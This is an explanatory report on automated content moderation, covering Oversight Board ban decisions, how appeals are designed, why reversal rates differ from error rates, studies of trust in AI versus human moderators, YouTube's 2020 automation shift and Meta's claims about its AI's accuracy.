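Most of what is known about appeals against account bans comes from users whose appeals failed. Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* examines how activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users fared when they tried to recover posts or accounts through automated appeals, and finds worrying loopholes in both platforms' procedures.

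In June 2026 Meta's Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban the account, but criticised how the company had treated both the journalist and the account's owner.

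Meta hadn't promptly reviewed either threat. It found them and closed the account only after the journalist had complained twice to employees she knew. Someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. The Board thought the delay had also been unfair to the account's owner, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but only by stopping it from broadcasting live. Instagram doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules, so the next penalty was a permanent ban. The Board suggested that Meta could instead stop people from posting for a set period.

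Even a user who read all of Meta's published rules couldn't have known what penalties to expect. According to one page, an account could lose the right to post for 30 days after five strikes (Meta's term for recorded violations), but according to another, this could happen after ten. The restrictions on the second page applied only to Facebook, and Meta hadn't published a full list of restrictions for Instagram.

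More than 750 people sent the Board usable comments. Most had lost accounts and either didn't understand why or thought Meta's reason was wrong. Some couldn't find a way to appeal, and others reported that Meta had rejected their appeal within moments. A few had opened new accounts to buy Meta's paid support, but Meta closed those too because banned users may not open new ones. The commenters had grievances, so their comments can't show how often bans are mistaken, but they describe much the same problems as the individual cases in the press.

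The Oversight Board set out principles for the whole industry. It said banned users should still be able to see why they were banned and the status of their appeal. They should be able to argue their case in writing, perhaps with labels such as "it's satire" that point to an exception in the rule. In the Board's view, running the same facts through the same automated process again isn't an effective appeal. The Board also said companies should publish how many accounts they ban, under which rules, and in which regions and languages.

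None of this binds Meta. The case was a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations, though it expects to make some in later account cases. The Board also cannot hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts. It could take this case only because Meta referred it.

Meta referred the next known account case as well. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, it concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. A human reviewer found the violation after two users reported the account, and the owner never appealed. In both cases, people at Meta had examined the account before the company banned it. The commenters, by contrast, mostly complained about bans that seemed automatic, for things they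 said they hadn't done, followed by appeals that nobody seemed to read. The Board has not yet announced a case like that.

### Does a person have to read every appeal?

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) make eight recommendations on behalf of the campaign group EFF. Users should be able to explain the context of a removed post, and human moderators should decide every appeal promptly. Software should help moderators by flagging and sorting posts, but not replace them. Companies should disclose when they use automation, audit it regularly for bias, assess its effect on human rights, and hold outside suppliers to the same standards. The last two recommendations are that governments should neither force platforms to automate nor dictate design choices that favour particular kinds of speech.

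The Oversight Board makes the more limited request that companies prioritize human review in borderline cases. It accepts that better AI could make the reviews themselves more accurate.

European law may require even less. The recital explaining the complaints rule refers to complaint-handling systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used". Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this phrase calls for human review of the system, not of each complaint. On that reading, a company could let a language model draft thousands of decisions while qualified staff set its instructions and check a sample. The user who posted the film comment would have a legal right to complain, but perhaps no right to have a person read the complaint.

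TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from an association of moderation professionals, says companies usually handle appeals in the same way as the original decisions, and defends this as a way to keep decisions consistent. If appeal reviewers read a rule more generously than the moderators do, a post could come down, go back up and come down again. This is a good argument for using the same rule in both places, but a weaker one for using the same software and information, because the appeal may then repeat the mistake the user is complaining about. For instance, a reviewer may need a hacked user's login records, which might not have been part of the original decision.

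Human review of appeals is more affordable than it might seem from the total number of posts. If reviewers had spent two minutes on each of the about 1.3 million successful appeals under Facebook's nudity rule in the last quarter of 2024, the work would have taken around 43,000 hours, or about 90 full-time jobs. If four appeals had failed for every one that succeeded, reviewing them all would have taken about 450 full-time jobs. These are rough guesses for one rule on one service, and a difficult case takes much longer than two minutes, but a company of Meta's size could employ that many people.

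Volunteer moderators have fewer resources. Reddit's moderators permanently banned over 4.9 million users from its communities in 2021, and Atreja and colleagues calculate that if only 5 percent of them appealed, the volunteers would face about 250,000 appeals. After interviewing moderators, the team built a tool that requires banned users to answer questions about their behaviour and their understanding of the community's rules before moderators see their appeals.

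The team tested the tool for four months in r/pics, a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. When a banned user appealed, the team randomly assigned them to either the new process or the usual one. About 70 percent of users in the new process gave up before finishing. Among those whose appeals contained abusive language, 91 percent gave up. Moderators therefore read only 30 percent of the appeals in the new process, but they granted roughly as many as under the usual one.

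This suggests that a little extra effort deters mostly people with weak cases. This approach may not work as well on a large commercial platform. Questions about past behaviour make sense for someone who insulted another member, but a user banned because of a hacked account or a software fault has nothing to reflect on. People who write poorly in the platform's language might also give up, even if they have a good case.

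### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The Reddit experiment also shows that the results of appeals can be misleading. Moderators read far fewer appeals but granted about as many, so the success rate among those they read more than tripled. The tool had changed only who completed an appeal, not the accuracy of the original bans.

Many people never appeal moderation decisions. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about moderation, and *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who hadn't appealed didn't know how, and others expected no answer. Appeal figures therefore miss mistaken removals when the affected users think appealing is pointless.

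Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, and 10,000 of the removals are mistakes, an error rate of 10 percent. The reversal rate, meaning the share of appeals that succeed, could still take very different values:

| How appeals work | Appeals against mistakes | Appeals against correct removals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long form, careful reviewers | 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 53% |
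| A single click, careful reviewers | 4,000 | 27,000 | 4,000 | 13% |
| A long form, the original software again | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 5% |

In this example, careful reviewers reverse every mistake they see and no correct removals, while the original software corrects only one in ten of its own mistakes. The platform with the worst appeals process therefore has the lowest reversal rate, which it could wrongly present as evidence of accuracy. A critic could also wrongly take the 53 percent in the top row to mean that most removals were mistakes. The reversal rate would equal the error rate if people appealed mistaken and correct removals equally often and the reviewers were always right.

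The results of outside dispute bodies are even less representative. Only people who know these bodies exist use them, and many will have already lost one appeal and cared enough to continue. A body that sides with most of its users may be receiving unusually strong cases.

Estimating the error rate requires checking a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed, as Meta does for its precision figures. Reversal figures are more useful for finding particular faults. For example, a sudden rise in successful appeals in one language would be a good reason to examine that language's classifier, as long as the appeals process had not changed.

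### When the user objects to the rule

Facebook was following its own rule when it deleted Tom Egeland's post of the photograph *The Terror of War*, so even a perfect appeals process would not have helped him. He needed someone with the power to change the rule or make an exception to it.

Written exceptions can settle some disputes of this kind. If a rule on nudity exempts news reporting, a user can argue that the exemption applies, and the Oversight Board's proposed labels would make that easier. But somebody has to write the exception first, and a label doesn't help a user who thinks the rule protects the wrong people or shouldn't exist. Participants in the 2020 experiment who questioned the purpose of moderation had no option to select for that objection.

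Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) want platforms to build disagreement over speech norms into their AI systems. They propose giving different parts of the system separate functions, as in the separation of powers, and using "contesting algorithms" to challenge the platform's decisions, as opposing sides do in court. In the case of the photograph, one such algorithm might generate arguments for its news value before anyone removed it. This could bring neglected arguments into a decision without the user having to complain. But people would still have to choose which views the contesting algorithms represent and who settles the argument. If the platform made both choices, the challenge would not be independent of it.

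The elected boards and random juries from the workshops would give users more direct influence over the rules, but they would have to attract far more interest than Facebook's old vote on policy changes did. A jury of 1,000 people drawn from the whole site might include very few members of the group whose language or pictures were in dispute, so it could easily reproduce the majority's view.

Appeals could still help change a rule if companies treated them as evidence about it. When Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, Facebook had reason to look for other Native Americans whom the same software had suspended, and to ask whether the real-name check worked for them. If companies had to search for similar cases after each successful appeal, people who never complained would benefit too. Unsuccessful appeals can also show that thousands of users object to a correctly enforced rule, which the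 company's error rate doesn't measure. The company could still ignore those objections, and the European complaints procedure doesn't oblige it to rewrite a lawful rule that its users dislike.

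## Do people trust automated decisions less than human ones?

In most experiments, people judging the removal of somebody else's post trusted the decision about as much when told that software had made it as when told that a person had. People are warier of software when a post is ambiguous, and they prefer a panel of experts to an algorithm, but agreeing with a decision matters more to them than who made it. Users who have lost their own posts or accounts are much less satisfied, though they aren't clearly more hostile to software than to human moderators.

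### Impartial but literal-minded

People have two conflicting expectations of automated decisions. One is that machines are accurate and impartial, because they apply the same rule to everyone and have no political opinions. The other is that machines can't make subjective judgements, so they will misread jokes, quotations and banter. Molina and Sundar, in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, call these the positive and negative "machine heuristics" (mental shortcuts). Someone who posts the film comment "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" and learns that software will judge it may be glad that the software holds no grudge against them, or worry that it will take the threat literally.

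Molina and Sundar found that people who distrust other humans tend to think better of machines. Someone who thinks human moderators are politically biased may see software as a way to avoid them.

People's views of automated decisions also depend on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2018 American experiment in which people judged algorithms and human managers about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling work. They considered algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating staff, because they thought software lacked intuition and found it dehumanising for a machine to assess people. Moderation includes nearly mechanical tasks, such as checking whether an upload matches the Christchurch video, as well as tasks that take judgement, such as deciding whether an insult between friends is abusive.

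### Watching a stranger's post come down

*Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run in April 2020 with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. On an unnamed social media site, each participant saw a post containing either swearing or hate speech against foreigners, then a notice that the site had removed it. The notice attributed the decision either to an employee called John, Joost or Pedro, depending on the country, or to an algorithm called ModerHate. It gave no reason beyond a breach of the rules, linked to the site's guidelines, or named the specific offence. Each participant was randomly assigned one combination of post, moderator and explanation.

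Participants then used seven-point scales to rate the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure, transparency, the moderator's legitimacy, and their trust in the moderator. The trust questions included whether the moderator was honest when evaluating posts.

When the post contained swearing and the notice gave no reasons, the human moderator scored 0.07 points lower than the algorithm on trust, 0.06 lower on procedural fairness, 0.02 lower on outcome fairness and 0.02 higher on legitimacy. Chance could explain all four differences, and the estimates were precise enough to make a human advantage of more than a quarter of a point unlikely on any measure.

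Gonçalves and colleagues had predicted that people would find the algorithm less transparent. In fact it scored higher, but only when the notice gave no reason:

| Average transparency rating (1 to 7) | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 4.90 | 4.66 |
| Link to the guidelines | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| Specific reason | 5.26 | 5.33 |

This result is odd because participants learned no more about how ModerHate worked than about how John did. The name "ModerHate" may have helped, since unlike "John" it suggests what the program was looking for. The ratings measure how well informed people felt, so a company could raise them without disclosing anything about its software.

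When an algorithm removed a post, giving only a link to the guidelines lowered trust by 0.26 points and perceived outcome fairness by 0.28, compared with giving no reason. With a human moderator, the link didn't lower perceived outcome fairness. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that people expect an algorithm to tailor its response to the case and are disappointed by a general page of rules, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. Naming the specific offence made the algorithm seem more transparent, by 0.41 points, but didn't increase trust in it. The effect on trust was 0.24 points more positive for the human moderator.

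The post itself had a much larger effect than any of these. Participants rated removing hate speech as 0.92 points fairer than removing swearing, whether a person or an algorithm had removed the post. The more they agreed with a post, the less fair they found its removal.

The algorithm's task in the experiment was easy, since both posts were plainly offensive and the site had banned that kind of language. Participants never saw it make a mistake. Facebook funded the research through an unrestricted gift but had no part in designing or reporting it.

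In another online experiment, Wang and others showed 478 people decisions to remove hate speech, and varied whether AI, a person or both together had made them. Participants trusted and were willing to accept all three kinds of decision about equally. When the notice explained the removal of hate speech against Muslims, participants trusted a joint decision more than one made by a person alone. This difference did not appear for hate speech against gay people. It is hard to see why the effect of an explanation would depend on which group the hate speech targeted, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before a platform relies on the result.

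### Letting people add to the software's word list

Trust in software may also depend on whether people can contribute to its decisions. In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) asked 676 people to use a system that classified posts containing hate speech or suicidal thoughts. They varied whether AI, a person or both had classified the post, and whether the system had flagged it. One group received no information about how the system worked, a second group received this information, and a third received it and could also give the system feedback.

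Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that, on average, participants trusted AI as much as they trusted people. Their trust rose when the AI made them think of machines as accurate and objective, and fell when it made them think of machines as unable to judge nuances of language. Participants who gave the AI feedback, by adding words to the list it had selected for classifying posts, trusted it as much as a human editor. Molina and Sundar attribute this gain in trust to a greater sense of agency.

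The 676 participants were spread over 18 combinations of conditions, only about 38 in each, so the average comparison between AI and humans is more reliable than any finding about a single combination.

Users can also feel a sense of agency without having control over moderation. A user who adds a word to a list influences later decisions only if the company uses the word. Vaccaro's experiments with social media feeds showed that people can be more satisfied when they have settings, even if the settings do nothing. A platform might therefore gain the same trust by collecting suggestions and ignoring them. If it used them, it would have to guard against organised groups trying to get their opponents' vocabulary blocked.

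### Ambiguous posts and failed decisions

Marie Ozanne and colleagues (2022) used a more realistic setting, a simulated social network that participants visited at least twice a day for two days. Participants saw a comment from one user to another, both really bots, that was either clearly harassment or ambiguous. The moderator was a person, an AI or unidentified. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* reports that participants trusted all three about equally when the harassment was clear, but were more likely to question the AI's decision and the system's accountability when it was ambiguous.

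Ozanne interprets this as ambiguity reviving people's existing biases about machine errors. But the doubt may not be a bias. If participants doubted the AI because the comment needed context, they had a good reason, since tests of older classifiers found that they did worst on reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and banter, where wording alone is a poor guide.

Gonçalves and colleagues expected people to prefer a human moderator for hate speech, because recognising it takes more judgement than recognising a swear word, but they found no such preference. This is compatible with the previous result, since the hate speech in their study was easy to recognise. People seem to care more about whether a particular post is open to doubt than about its category.

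Experiments outside moderation suggest that people also judge software more harshly when things go wrong. In *How do people react to AI failure?*, Jones-Jang and Park (2023) gave 541 Americans one of two stories that ended badly. In one, a patient died after brain surgery. In the other, the participant lost a lawsuit against someone who had stolen half a million dollars of their savings. The surgeon or jury was either human or an "AI Robot". On a scale from 1 to 5, fairness ratings averaged 2.72 for humans and 2.28 for AI, about a third of a standard deviation apart.

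People expected AI to perform consistently, so they were more disappointed when it failed. They also thought it had less control over the result, which made them more forgiving, but this effect was weaker than the disappointment. One flaw is that the human surgeon was a veteran with a Harvard degree, while the robot had no credentials. However, the jury story had no such imbalance and produced the same result.

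A death in surgery is very different from a deleted comment, but if people react similarly on social media, a publicised mistake by moderation software would reduce trust in the platform more than the same mistake by a human reviewer.

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, compared human and AI fact-checkers in an experiment with 291 American adults. They found that trust depended on how much the system's interface activated people's positive beliefs about machines. Fact-checkers label claims instead of deleting them, so the result applies most directly to soft moderation.

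### Experts, contractors, algorithms and juries

When an experiment compares software with "a human", participants may have different kinds of people in mind. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) therefore compared an algorithm with paid contractors, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users. They expected people to see the jury as the most legitimate, because it would be independent of the company and represent its users.

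The 93 participants were American Facebook users who worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The researchers collected 58 real posts, asked 56 other people whether Facebook should remove each one, and kept nine that divided opinion. These involved incitement to violence, hate speech or misinformation. Each participant judged four decisions, one by each kind of moderator. The researchers randomly assigned which post the participant saw and whether the moderator had removed it or left it up. They revealed only at the end that they had invented the decisions.

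After each decision, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5:

- They were satisfied with how the moderator had handled the post.
- The moderator was trustworthy.
- It could be fair and impartial.
- Facebook should keep using it.
- It should have the authority to make such decisions.

Adding up the ratings gave a legitimacy score between 5 and 25.

The expert panel scored 1.81 points higher than the algorithm and 1.68 points higher than the jury. The panel's 1.02-point lead over the contractors and the contractors' 0.78-point lead over the algorithm could both be due to chance. With only 93 participants, the lack of a clear difference between contractors and the algorithm doesn't show that people regard them as equally legitimate. The data are compatible with anything from a lead of about two points for the contractors to a small lead for the algorithm.

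Whether participants agreed with a decision affected their legitimacy scores about four times as much as whether experts or an algorithm made it. Participants had said how strongly they thought Facebook should remove each post. The legitimacy score was about 7.4 points higher when a decision completely matched a participant's view than when it went completely against it, and the difference was similar for every kind of moderator. Part of this effect is built into the score, since one of its five statements is about satisfaction with the decision. But Pan and colleagues also analysed each statement separately and found consistent results.

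At the end, participants chose the moderators they found most and least trustworthy and impartial. Some chose more than one:

| | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

About half of the people who called the algorithm the most impartial said it had no beliefs or agenda. Half of those who called it the least trustworthy said it lacked human understanding. Many participants evidently thought a moderator could be impartial and still make mistakes. People who trusted the algorithm the most still often attached conditions, such as a fair design, checks on its decisions or an appeal to a person.

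Participants suspected contractors of following their own prejudices or the company's agenda. They also expected jury members to impose their own views, and some objected that a randomly chosen user could be anybody. Forty-two percent of participants said in some form that groups are more trustworthy or impartial moderators than individuals. Experts had the advantage of being a trained group, although the survey barely specified their field of expertise.

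An expert panel can't review millions of posts, but Pan and colleagues suggest that it could write the guidelines and hear appeals in the most controversial cases. Software or contractors would still make most decisions, so users who trust the panel might not trust the removals they experience.

### When the post is your own

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied people with a personal stake in a decision, unlike bystanders, who have little to lose from a removal. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to assess an algorithm that would supposedly decide who received a qualification that gives access to better-paid tasks. They told each worker at random that they had passed or failed, and showed them figures in which the algorithm had either similar error rates for all demographic groups or much higher rates for some.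 Passing raised the workers' fairness ratings more than the absence of group bias did.

Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Sixty percent disagreed that the removal was fair, while 24 percent agreed, and 73 percent hadn't suspected that moderators would remove the post. Users who had suspected it found the removal fairer, and those who had spent longer writing their posts found it less fair.

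Users' main complaint was missing information. In their written comments, 37 percent said they didn't know why their post was removed, while only 4 percent complained of mistakes by automated tools. The roughly 40 percent who recalled receiving an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair, especially if the explanation told them something new. Users also rated removals as fairer when the rules were clear. But those who had read the rules beforehand found the removal less fair, perhaps because they had tried to comply and lost the post anyway.

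Of the 360 users who had received an explanation, 51 percent thought a bot had sent it, 20 percent thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. Their answers had no detectable connection with how fair they found the removal. This is fairly weak evidence that people don't mind automation. Moderators often send ready-made texts, so a message from a person can read like one from a bot. A bot may also deliver the explanation for a decision a person made. Only 8 percent of the users the team contacted completed the survey, and they may have had stronger feelings than the rest.

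Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined what Reddit users did after a removal instead of asking how they felt. They collected 11.8 million moderation notices from 2021 to 2025 and used usernames to classify the senders as bots, individual moderators or accounts shared by a moderation team. For each recipient, they estimated the probability that the user withdrew, meaning that their posting fell unusually sharply, and the probability that they kept breaking rules. They counted users who did neither as compliant.

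On average, users were 4.5 percentage points more likely to comply after a notice from a bot than after one from an individual moderator, and 7.2 points less likely to withdraw. They were most likely to withdraw after notices from shared team accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot's notice feels less like a personal judgement, while an anonymous team seems impossible to argue with.

These findings are observational, and bots handle different cases from human moderators. Among notices with an identifiable reason, 62 percent of those from bots concerned problems with the account, compared with 17 percent of those from individual moderators. Some of these problems are easy to fix. For example, a user whose account is too new to post only has to wait. Bots kept their advantage within each type of violation, but they may have handled the clearer cases. Compliance also differs from trust,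 since someone may follow a bot's instructions simply because the community is the best place to discuss their hobby.

### Why bystanders accept what banned users resent

The table compares the main studies of moderation:

| Study | Who judged | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves and colleagues | Bystanders | Algorithm or employee, explanation, type of post | Similar trust, and the algorithm seemed more transparent when the notice gave no reason |
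| Wang and others | Bystanders | AI, person or both, with or without an explanation | Similar trust and acceptance |
| Molina and Sundar | Bystanders | AI, person or both, information and user input, flagged or not | Similar trust, and user input increased trust in AI |
| Ozanne and colleagues | Bystanders | AI, person or unknown, clear or ambiguous comment | More doubt about AI, but only for ambiguous comments |
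| Pan and colleagues | Bystanders | Four kinds of moderator, post removed or left up | Experts above algorithm and jury, with agreement mattering more |
| Jhaver and colleagues | Affected users | Explanations and other circumstances of real removals | 60% found the removal unfair, with no detectable link to a bot or human explanation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Affected users | Bot, individual or team account | More compliance and less withdrawal after notices from bots |

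Bystanders can be calm about automated moderation while banned users are angry, and part of the explanation is what researchers mean by trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a methodological review of 83 studies of trust in AI-assisted decisions. According to the review, trust should involve vulnerability, meaning that the person who trusts has something to lose, but many of the studies left this out. The participants who rated ModerHate risked nothing, so they were giving an opinion of a moderator they didn't have to depend on. Camille Hanson did depend on Meta's decisions, because her business relied on the accounts that Meta wrongly banned.

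The bystander experiments also varied little more than the moderator's label. John and ModerHate removed the same post and sent the same kind of notice. When a real company automates its moderation, it may also cut the number of people who can answer a complaint. Jasmine Ault, who also lost her accounts, paid for support and reached a chatbot. An experiment can show that the word "AI" does little harm to trust without testing the effect of having nobody to talk to. The appeal experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues came closer to the users' situation because its decisions went against the participants, but none of them lost a real account.

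Averages can also hide a small number of very unhappy people. If platforms had wrongly banned one in 1,000 users, a representative sample of 2,870 people would include about three of them. Even if all three gave the lowest rating, the average on a seven-point scale would fall by less than a hundredth of a point. To learn how a wrongful ban affects trust, researchers would have to seek out people who had been wrongly banned.

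Complaints from banned users show that losing an account without an adequate explanation destroys trust. But they include no comparison with similar users banned by a person, so they don't show how much of the damage is due to software.

None of these studies directly tests the critics' claim that automation makes people trust platforms less. Most measure trust in one moderator or one decision, and Gonçalves and colleagues deliberately left their platform unnamed. A user could think software as good as a contractor and still distrust Meta for replacing its reviewers to save money. Yu, Otto and colleagues (2024) point out in *A systematic review of the effects of AI-assisted moderation* that research also concentrates on the removal of harmful content. Less is therefore known about hidden reductions in reach, which may damage trust more because users can only guess whether they have happened.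 Removals can go unnoticed too. Of the users Jhaver and colleagues surveyed, 42 percent didn't know their post was gone until the survey invitation arrived, and they considered the removal less fair than users who already knew did.

### When is trust deserved?

The experiments measure how far people trust a system given what they believe about it. They don't measure whether the system deserves that trust by doing what people rely on it to do. In the study by Pan and colleagues, all four kinds of moderator made decisions at random, so none deserved more trust than another. Participants still rated the expert panel above the algorithm and the jury, purely because of how it was described. In the three-country experiment, the average trust rating was 5.27 out of 7, although ModerHate and the human moderators were fictional.

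A platform can try to increase trust by making better decisions or only by improving its image. Friendly explanations and a box for suggestions might raise trust even if the system keeps making the same mistakes. Zhou and colleagues warn that companies could use findings like theirs to write notices that keep users on the platform, rather than to treat users fairly.

Users' ratings are a particularly poor test of bias. In the experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu, workers who had passed tended to rate the algorithm favourably even when they saw that it made many more errors for some groups. Most people on a large platform never have a post wrongly removed, so a survey could show high satisfaction while speakers of one dialect lose far more posts than everyone else, and an audit is needed to find that out.

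Distrust can be undeserved too. If people forgive a human reviewer for a mistake they would condemn in software, they may prefer the moderator that makes more mistakes. Molina told Penn State that people's trust in AI should reflect what the technology is like, not their politics or a general distrust of others. That means trusting a system more for the tasks it does well and less for the others. For example, it makes sense to trust hash matching to recognise a known video more than a classifier's decision about a joke.

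The right level of trust also differs between users of the same system. Arabic speakers would be right to rely less than English speakers on the safety models that Sabadin and colleagues tested. To judge how much to trust a system, users need error rates for their own language, which Meta's global precision figure doesn't provide.

People rely on a platform to correct its mistakes as well as to be accurate. Even if only one ban in 1,000 were a mistake, a wrongly banned person with no way to get the ban reversed would have good reason to distrust the process.

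## Would human moderators decide better?

People make moderation more accurate when they check what software has flagged, but there is little evidence that they would do better alone. After YouTube sent many of its reviewers home in 2020, a larger share of its removals seems to have been mistaken. Meta now says that its newest AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff, but it hasn't published the tests. Human reviewers also work in a hurry, disagree with each other and have their own biases, and the work can harm them.

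### Ten comments, judged three ways

In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared how software, professionals and ordinary users judged the same real comments from the American news portal AOL. An AI system from OpenWeb, which supplies AOL's comment technology, had either published each comment or held it back, and a paid moderator had then made the final decision. OpenWeb later asked 863 registered users whether each comment should stay on the site. Barnoy analysed their answers on ten comments, two each for violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexually explicit language and doxxing (revealing someone's private details).

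Users would have published the comments in 66 percent of their decisions. They agreed with the AI 65 percent of the time and with the professionals 54 percent of the time. Of the users, 523 agreed more often with the AI, 118 more often with the professionals, and the rest equally with both.

This is a smaller success for the AI than it seems. The users were lenient, and the AI published seven of the ten comments while the professionals allowed only five. Publishing all ten would have matched 66 percent of the users' answers, slightly more than the AI matched. Users also disagreed so much with each other that following the majority on every comment would have matched only 67 percent of their answers.

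The AI and the professionals made the same decision on six comments, so the gap between 65 and 54 percent comes entirely from the other four:

| Disputed comment | AI | Professional | Users who would publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing | Publish | Block | 78% |
| Sexually explicit | Publish | Block | 67% |
| Hate speech, first comment | Publish | Block | 58% |
| Hate speech, second comment | Hold | Publish | 50% |

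The doxxing comment alone accounts for more than half of the gap. It also shows why a decision that users agree with can still be wrong. A stranger's address may look harmless to most readers, but publishing it can put the person who lives there in danger. The professionals had to apply the site's rules, whereas the survey asked users what they thought should happen. In 35 percent of their decisions to publish, users said that the comment was toxic but not toxic enough to remove. Users and the professionals may have seen the same problem in a comment and disagreed only about whether to remove it.

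Ten comments are far too few to rank the three kinds of judge. Only one professional judged each comment, and a colleague might have decided differently. OpenWeb ran the survey itself, recruited volunteers by email and showed them no usernames, articles or earlier comments. The AI's "publish" decisions were also not final, because those comments appeared on the site but still went to a moderator for checking.

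### When the reviewers went home

The pandemic provided a larger, accidental test. YouTube normally sends videos flagged by its software to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. When many of those reviewers had to stay at home from March 2020, the company could either remove fewer videos or let software remove more without review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to remove more, knowing that some harmless videos would also be removed.

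The figures before the change come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*. Tubefilter (2020) reported the removals for the next two quarters, and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* reported the appeals:

| YouTube videos | October to December 2019 | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
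|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appealed | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Reinstated | 23,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 22% | 25% | 50% |

The reversal rate depends on who appeals, so it doesn't directly measure the error rate. But users appealed just under 3 percent of removals in both 2020 quarters, so a surge in appeals doesn't explain why the success rate doubled. The most likely explanation is that more of the removals were wrong. However, YouTube mostly stopped recording strikes against channels when no person had reviewed the removal. This gave users with weak cases less reason to appeal, which could have raised the success rate somewhat.

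The larger problem is that YouTube lost reviewers and, at the same time, deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. If YouTube had raised its removal thresholds instead, it would have missed more violations and wrongly removed fewer videos. So the figures show the value of a human check on that software at those settings, not how well people would moderate without the software.

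By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, said machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". In a later quarter, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, users appealed 482,453 of about 9.5 million removals and won 15 percent of the appeals. The return of human reviewers may have helped, but the software had also had time to improve. A larger share of users also appealed, and some of them probably had weaker cases.

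At Facebook, the loss of reviewers had almost the opposite effect on some kinds of content. The company acted on 1.7 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). It also acted on less child exploitation material on Instagram. Rosen (2020) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that people both reviewed such posts and helped improve the software that finds identical and near-identical copies.

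The shortage of reviewers can't explain the whole fall, because the number for suicide and self-injury was 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, before the pandemic. Instagram's figures recovered quickly. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) put its actions on suicide and self-injury at 1.3 million in the third quarter, up from 277,400 in the second, although Facebook still had fewer reviewers than usual.

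Facebook removed 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million in the first, as it expanded its software in several languages. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of these removals were mistakes. Facebook couldn't always offer appeals at the time, so it has no figures comparable to YouTube's.

A later loss of staff is even harder to interpret. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he dismissed nearly a third of the team responsible for user safety. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, cites research that found the average proportion of hate speech on Twitter quadrupled within weeks. But Musk also let more than 6,000 banned users return, and some people may have posted more abuse because they expected him to allow it.

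### Meta's claim that its AI beats its staff

The software of 2020 was mostly hash matching and older classifiers, so its failures are a poor guide to current language models. Meta says its new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. Constantin reported these figures in July 2026. Meta repeated them to the *Guardian* in November, adding that they are averages from its latest tests, in a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

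Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 posts break a rule, and that human reviewers find 800 of them and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. By Meta's figures, its AI would find 880 and wrongly remove 87. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, would rise from 89 to 91 percent. That would be a useful improvement, but users would still see many mistakes.

An average can also improve while some users are treated worse. If reviewers made 900 mistakes in English and 100 in Arabic, and the AI made 720 and 150, the total would fall by 13 percent, but mistakes in Arabic would rise by 50 percent. Some Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the AI handles nuance poorly, particularly outside English.

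To judge the claim, outsiders would need results from a random sample of posts that the AI and the reviewers had assessed independently. Meta would have to report wrongful removals and missed violations separately, for each rule and language. It would also have to describe the reviewers, since a specialist with ten minutes and access to the whole conversation is much harder to outperform than a contractor with a few seconds.

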